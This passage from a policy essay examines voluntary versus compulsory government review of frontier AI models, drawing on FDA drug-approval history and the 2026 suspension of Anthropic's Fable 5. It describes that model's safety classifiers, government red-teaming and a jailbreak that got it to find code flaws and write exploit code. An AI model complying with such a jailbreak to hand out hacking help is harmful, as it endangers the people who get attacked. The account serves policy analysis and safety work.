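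The prediction is plausible, but the government could still intervene in releases without a role in testing. Kahn cites press reports that, before any order existed, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model almost as good at hacking. Without an agreed test, officials have less to justify such decisions with.

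Opponents also expect review to help large companies. Lyons notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and that established developers can absorb compliance costs that would keep a start-up out of the market. Stout fears a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. The framework's secrecy makes this worse. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations signed the letter asking the White House to publish it.

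For now, the framework's reported exemptions leave most of the burden on the largest companies, which disagreed about the May draft. The main problem for small developers is not knowing the rules, which the White House could solve by publishing them.

The most serious objection is that an official who can hold up a release can ask for concessions on what the model may say. Loesel imagines officials first asking for proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later asking why it disagrees with federal policy. Stout expects similar pressure over lawful content. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which began when the company insisted on safety limits in its military contracts. He thinks it would have gone very differently if the government could have blocked Anthropic's releases.

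That danger is greatest when the reviewer has a veto and no clear limits. The order's benchmark measures hacking, not opinions, but an order is easy to replace, and a law could be firmer. The Cato Institute, in its analysis of a bill on AI standards, recommends content-neutral requirements limited to a list of catastrophic harms. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, wants Congress to set the limits for much the same reason, although he dislikes drug-style approval. So fear of political meddling can lead people to want more law as well as less.

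### Drug lag

Both camps take their main evidence from medicine. The approval process delays useful drugs, a problem called drug lag, and this harms patients who go without them in the meantime. Critics of the FDA also point to drugs that companies never develop because approval would cost more than the drugs could earn.

FDA review has delayed drugs. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA typically took two years or more to review an application after the 1962 amendments. Government auditors found that four of the five foreign countries they studied were 6 to 18 months faster. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it reached Europe. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, experts estimate that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

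From 1968 to 1972 the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Its staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block them. Frances Kelsey had used much the same power to keep thalidomide off the US market.

Regulators have a reason to be slow. It is much easier to identify a child harmed by a bad drug than a patient who died because a good drug came late. An FDA commissioner in the 1970s said that his agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

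An AI reviewer would probably feel the same pressure. This is the best argument the drug record offers for voluntary review, because a cautious official without a veto cannot hold a model back for years. But the harm from delay is smaller for AI models. Drug delays lasted years and often left patients without a good alternative, while a 30-day review leaves users with the previous model for another month.

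### Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the stricter rules were worth their cost. He first counted drugs containing a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a model of drug development based on 1948 to 1962. He assumed that companies aim for a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. He also assumed that each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the drugs already available (about two-thirds, by his estimate). He then ran the model as if Congress had changed nothing. The model predicted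 about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

Having fewer drugs would be good if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman expected doctors to gradually stop prescribing drugs that did not work, so he compared sales and prices one year and four years after launch. Demand for the drugs introduced just before the amendments barely fell. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, so the law had saved them little.

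Peltzman measured the loss with consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Each year's new drugs provided $51.9 million of surplus annually before the amendments and $9.9 million after. Because a drug keeps providing benefits for years, he divided the $42 million difference by a 10% discount rate to get a total loss of $420 million for each year's missing drugs. After adjusting for waste and for how long the benefits last, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

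The main criticism of Peltzman is that he blamed the law for all of the decline. Gieringer points out that the slowdown began before the amendments took effect and also occurred in other countries. Drug companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had partial answers. His model accounted for the earlier fall, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The decline was also steeper in the United States than in Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Still, 15 years of data are a weak basis for predicting what the industry would have done after thalidomide without the amendments.

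Peltzman's test for useless drugs is shakier. It works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug helps, and Seidman doubts that they can learn much without large controlled trials, since many patients get better anyway. Peltzman checked his result against the American Medical Association's drug reviews. On a deliberately harsh reading of them, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He thought the difference was too uncertain to prove an improvement, though it suggests one.

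The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman objected that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two beta blockers, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol's maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes.

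Later research supports the view that strict approval reduces the supply of drugs. Gieringer cites a 1981 study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had cut introductions of new drugs by 60%. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more companies entered the market and prices fell after Congress eased the rules for generic drugs in 2017, and that faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought enormous net benefits.

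Faster review also has risks. Reforms around 1980 cut the FDA's approval times for important drugs by as much as 40%. One drug that went through the fast track, the arthritis treatment Oraflex, proved toxic to 61 people in Britain and 11 in the United States before it came off the market in 1982.

### Costly approval and optional review

Peltzman's 1973 paper compared two compulsory systems, since new drugs already needed safety clearance before 1962, and it left out the amendments' effects on safety. It suggests that requiring proof of effectiveness was expensive, but it does not estimate what would happen if companies could ignore the FDA. Its result is often used to support claims about that anyway. The vaccine evidence has the same limit, because makers still needed the agency's permission, though they got it sooner.

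Gieringer argues for something close to optional review. He would let patients take any drug they liked, with clear warnings about what was unknown, and have the FDA inform people instead of forbidding sales. He believes warnings would prevent at least as many injuries as bans. Even if he is right about medicine, the idea suits AI badly, because an AI model used for hacking harms people who never chose to use it, while a patient who ignores a warning mostly risks his own health.

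The best drug evidence for voluntary review comes from the pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared the drugs that Britain and the United States introduced between 1962 and 1971. According to Seidman, he found that Britain had gained from getting effective drugs sooner, with only a small increase in side effects. From 1964 to 1971, Britain's drug reviewers had no legal power to keep a product off the market. But the industry had promised not to sell drugs that they rejected, so a British company had much less freedom to ignore a bad result than an American AI developer has under the order.

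## The case that the scheme is voluntary only in name

Under the executive order, an American developer can release a model whatever the government's testers think of it. Critics argue that developers of the most capable models don't have this freedom in practice. They call the scheme de facto licensing because, in their view, the government punishes developers that release models without its approval. Their evidence comes mainly from June 2026. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to.

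### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came without the safeguards against hacking and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the group of trusted partners that had been using the first Mythos model since April.

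Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. If a user asked for help with a cyberattack, a classifier would block the request and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. This created a safety margin, because a user who got past a classifier might only get an answer to one of those probably harmless requests.

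The US government had helped to test these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch red-teaming, or deliberate attacks to find weak points, by the government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, although UK AISI had made some progress towards one in a short first attempt.

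Anthropic did not specify how many of those hours the government put in or what officials concluded. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic does not say this in either of its own accounts of the episode, so it is safer to assume only that officials had tested the safeguards and had not stopped the launch.

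### The jailbreak and the letter

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how their findings reached the government. The researchers discovered a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

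The two sides describe the jailbreak very differently. Anthropic's statement of 12 June said that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

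Officials thought the jailbreak had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. They also said that five companies besides Amazon had found it, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic, and more than 80 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose. The jailbreak was therefore probably minor, unless officials had evidence that they have not published.

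The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which restrict giving a technology to foreigners, including those inside the country. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

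The letter did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Amodei rang him that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

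### Did Anthropic refuse?

The next day, David Sacks gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting the continued sale of its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

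Other officials complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off their first warnings and had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Several sources told the outlet that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order.

People close to Anthropic deny most of this. They say there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They say officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its public statement, Anthropic also complains that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

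These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic evidently spent the afternoon arguing that the jailbreak was minor, and officials who wanted the model offline at once could have taken this as a refusal. Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to fix the flaw, which is slightly different from denying that it declined to withdraw the model. Neither account suggests that Anthropic had refused to let the government test the model.

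The "first test case" claim is awkward for the administration. The order had created no duty to take part, and the framework was not due until 1 August, so it is hard to see what Anthropic would have had to do to pass. If officials did tell the company they would judge its release under the order, they were already treating the order as more than a request.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were also poor before anyone found the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive the first Mythos model, which the administration approved. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency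 export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by 16 June their talks with officials had stalled. The officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's earlier changes inadequate and made it do more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this technique blocked.

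The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations listed in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls still applied to everyone the administration had not explicitly approved. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but returning it first made sense because the government knew exactly who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the original letter.

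Lutnick attached conditions. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He also wrote that the department could put the restrictions back.

In its own account, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
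- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them see its reports on hostile activity before publication.
- It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presents its new promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with government testers, but they go further than the order. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, while Anthropic's promise of early access covers any ability that matters to national security. The order also calls for access to the model, but not for staff or computing power. It is difficult to call the promises entirely voluntary, because Anthropic made them to a department that had just taken its best products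 off the market and kept the option of doing so again.

The company wrote on 12 June that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. On 30 June it asked for regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release its next models, GPT-5.6, to the public. They came in three sizes: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, as CAISI's testing agreements encourage. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the models at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". O'Brien puts the number of customers at about 20.

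It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that it submitted names and officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. These descriptions could all refer to the same procedure, which amounts to a veto if OpenAI drops any customer that officials object to.

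OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It also wrote that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the company did not consider the arrangement sustainable.

OpenAI said it agreed because the limited release was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If it had felt free to ignore the request, it could have released broadly that same day, so it apparently expected refusing to delay it longer than agreeing would.

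No published finding explains the delay. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found bugs in two web browsers and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the top level of its own hacking-risk scale. The limits also covered Terra, which OpenAI describes as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale to the public. The announcement does not make clear whether officials asked OpenAI to include the cheaper models or OpenAI chose to keep the three together.

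CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released all three models to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

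The scheme can fairly be called voluntary as a description of the law. OpenAI did not apply for a licence, nobody had threatened it in public, and the delay lasted only 13 days. But OpenAI had wanted an open launch on 26 June and waited until its talks with officials were over.

### The argument for de facto licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. In a June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he treated the two cases as proof that he was right.

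Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, thought the second case mattered more than the first. After 12 June, the administration may have been singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military contracts. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the request to OpenAI ruled out that explanation, because OpenAI's model also had to wait even though the company had much better relations with the White House.

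Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he thinks the government's powers now amount to one, because it decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. He sees the export controls as an implicit threat behind every later request, and he is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

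Conner cannot prove what OpenAI was thinking, though the company's remark about the strongest path to wider release supports him. He also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries most that a president can use this power in secret. He imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic one. That is speculation, but the order contains no criteria that would rule it out.

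This system does differ from drug licensing. Developers release most AI models without asking anyone, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout June. A request is also different from an order, even when it comes from someone who can issue orders.

In one respect, though, the AI developer is worse off than the drug maker. A drug company can start selling once it wins approval, and the government normally has to give it notice and a chance to be heard before withdrawing that approval. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still had only 90 minutes' warning before the administration acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system. It accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that the administration acted after the release and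 without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

### Nobody knew the standard

People who disagree about licensing tend to share this last complaint. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had supported the May draft, found the legal basis for the controls plausible at first sight, but in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) he describes the government's action as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

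Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause before issuing the directive, and how long officials had given Anthropic to respond.

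The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that officials and Anthropic privately negotiated the terms that ended the dispute, so the next company has no guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI, whose own model was waiting at the time, could not see what the two sides were discussing.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find.

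Amazon's technique shows why such a scale would be useful. By Anthropic's account, it would score very low on the first two measures, since weaker models could do the same things and it unlocked only a narrow task. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to fix flaws in code is not an obscure trick. A scale would not have made officials and Anthropic agree, but they could have argued about something more specific than whether the jailbreak was "serious". Developers are not neutral judges of their own products, however, so the government would need its own view of which jailbreaks count as serious.

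### The case for an emergency

The administration's defenders can offer a more innocent explanation. Officials learned of a flaw in a powerful model that anyone could use, and they had no agreed procedure for handling it because the framework did not exist yet. They used the controls they had and lifted them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks said from the start that he wanted the controls lifted after a repair, and he denied that they had any connection with the company's earlier quarrels. OpenAI also described its limited release as a temporary step while the government worked out the framework.

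The timing fits this explanation. Both cases began within four weeks of the order and ended about three weeks before the framework was due. It would be unfair to judge a scheme entirely by what officials did before they finished designing it.

But the explanation fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 when the government asked for a limited release. Officials were worried about what the model could do in general, and they will have the same worry about every stronger model.

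Even in Anthropic's case, officials did not agree that a single flaw was the problem. Sacks wanted a repair, but another official told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick gave a third reason, the danger from foreign military intelligence. Fixing Amazon's jailbreak would do little about the other two concerns. Holding a model back while defenders prepare is close to the purpose of the order's partner stage, but the order leaves that choice to the developer.

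The controls also had no end date, and the government published no finding of harm, though one would expect both in an emergency measure. The Atlantic Council suggests that Congress should require a written finding before officials suspend a widely used model, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. Under those rules the government could still have acted on 12 June, and Anthropic would have known what it had to answer.

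Later comments from the Commerce Department make it harder to treat the June restrictions as a one-off. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that the restrictions rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call, and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. When members asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered.

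The emergency explains the haste in June, but not why the government is still willing to step in. The critics are largely right that review is not a free choice for the few developers at the frontier. But calling it "licensing" overstates how regular the system is. It is closer to a standing risk that officials will intervene if a powerful release worries them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI refused testing, so their cases don't show directly how the government would treat a company that did. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI and had let the government examine Fable 5's safeguards. It got into trouble for keeping a model on sale after officials had lost confidence in it. OpenAI showed the government its models in advance and did what it was asked.

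Representative Ami Bera raised that possibility at the July hearing. He praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026).

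## The case for making review compulsory, as it is for drugs

The argument for a law starts from Representative Bera's worry about the next developer. The developers that agree to a voluntary review are probably the more careful ones. A company that has cut corners on safety, or is desperate to catch up with a rival, has the most to fear from an outside test and can decline it. The Tennessee company that sold the 1937 elixir hadn't run its own tests on the product, so it seems unlikely that it would have volunteered for a government review.

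Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026). They called for binding government safety standards, and for independent auditors to check models whether or not the developer agreed. They granted that AI companies' recent promises of openness were progress, but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* would leave everyday problems, such as unreliable AI agents, to voluntary checks, but calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional".

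A law could also protect developers. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning, no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Congress could specify what reviewers test for, how long they may take and which court hears complaints. A law could also keep careful companies from falling behind, since a month's delay hurts a developer much less if its rivals have to wait too. But Congress would have to write these protections into the law, and a vague one could leave developers as uncertain as they are now.

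### Who would review, and who could block a release

Members of Congress have introduced several bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also from opposite parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran followed with the AI Kill Switch Act. A group of senators was negotiating another draft in September. Anthropic published its own framework for a law in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a more ambitious one on 30 November.

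| Proposal | Who reviews | What triggers review | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power | No release without taking part; accounts differ on whether the model must also pass |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | The developer's revenue and spending on AI | No approval needed, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
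| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A risk of catastrophic harm | Emergency orders to the developer |
| Senate draft | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary's request for proof of reasonable care | Yes, for unsafe models |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, with an agency checking their work | Computing power, plus revenue or research spending | Yes, with several options for how |
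| Amodei's November outline | Outside testers, and evaluators working inside the company | Commercial release, and use of a much stronger model to build the next | Government could block risky training |

Accounts of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill disagree on the central question of whether the government could block a model's release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer could not release a model to consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) found that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, who would only have to give it information or face a penalty. The second reading is probably right, in which case the department could get information on every powerful model but could not stop its release. The department would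 also send Congress a yearly recommendation for permanent oversight.

The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, and the department would have only 90 days to set up its testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The senators were still pressing for a vote a year later, Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would rely on private organisations for review. Every developer of a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to publish a report on its risks by the day of release. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge the company's whole approach to catastrophic risk and report at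 least every six months. It would not clear models one by one, so a company could release several between reports.

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court.

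No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Under this law, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong with Fable 5 and what would get the order lifted. But he might still have used export controls by citing foreign military intelligence instead of catastrophic risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses more on stopping models than on reviewing them. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Fines could reach $20 million a day.

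Less is public about the Senate draft, which a Senate aide and a lobbyist described to Reuters. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The law would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

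### What Anthropic and Amodei want

The framework in Anthropic (2026) would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act, starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. It would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It focuses on four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for these dangers and publish the results. An independent evaluator would then see the unredacted reports, examine the models and publish its own review.

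Anthropic is less definite about blocking, and lists options that it invites lawmakers to combine. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixes a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under that option, officials could not rely on their own assessment of the danger, so a phone call about a jailbreak would not have been enough to take Fable 5 offline. Another option would require the agency to go to court before acting.

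The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator cannot block a release. The two companies therefore disagree more about the power to block a release than about testing.

Amodei defended Anthropic's plan the same month in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, all useful products that can kill many people if their makers are careless. But he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, not the FDA. He evidently likes the FDA's power to block a product more than the time drug approval takes. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants the FDA to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments.

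Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covers much more than release. It proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a limit on how fast AI systems can build their own successors, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejects a general pause. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says he thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

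The outline was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democratic control of both chambers from January could change this, even if the White House objects. The states' experience suggests that a modest law is more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law.

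Despite the frequent comparison with drugs, hardly anyone proposes a similar approval process for AI models. Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, on its stricter reading, would clearly require each model to pass a government test before release. The other proposals mostly combine compulsory disclosure or outside checks with a power to intervene.

### How well the drug comparison holds up

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the company must carry out. They argue that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of harm, the harms may spread, and many companies affect how a model ends up working.

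The first difficulty is that a drug is a fixed substance, while a model can change after release. Its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that made it a new product. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that requires reassessing catastrophic risk. Similarly, a drug manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement before making major changes to how it produces a drug. But AI developers make changes much more often, and other companies then adapt the model further.

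A drug maker also names the disease and the dose, and the trials test that use, while a model has countless uses. But drug trials don't cover every use, since doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never considered. A reviewer of AI doesn't have to test every use either. Anthropic's four dangers are an attempt to pick out the uses that matter most, although a danger that nobody listed would go untested.

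The comparison is weakest on measurement. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then count heart attacks or deaths in each group. Nobody can run a trial like that for an AI catastrophe. Testers can measure a model's ability to write an exploit, but they have to guess how many criminals would use it, what they would attack and how well the victims would defend themselves. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from those without.

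Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The FDA weighs drugs in a similar way, but it has trial data. An AI verifier would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe with little more than informed judgement.

The case for compulsory review is in one way stronger for AI models than for drugs, because the victims of a model used for hacking are mostly not its users. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for the victims' safety, and market pressure alone is unlikely to produce enough testing.

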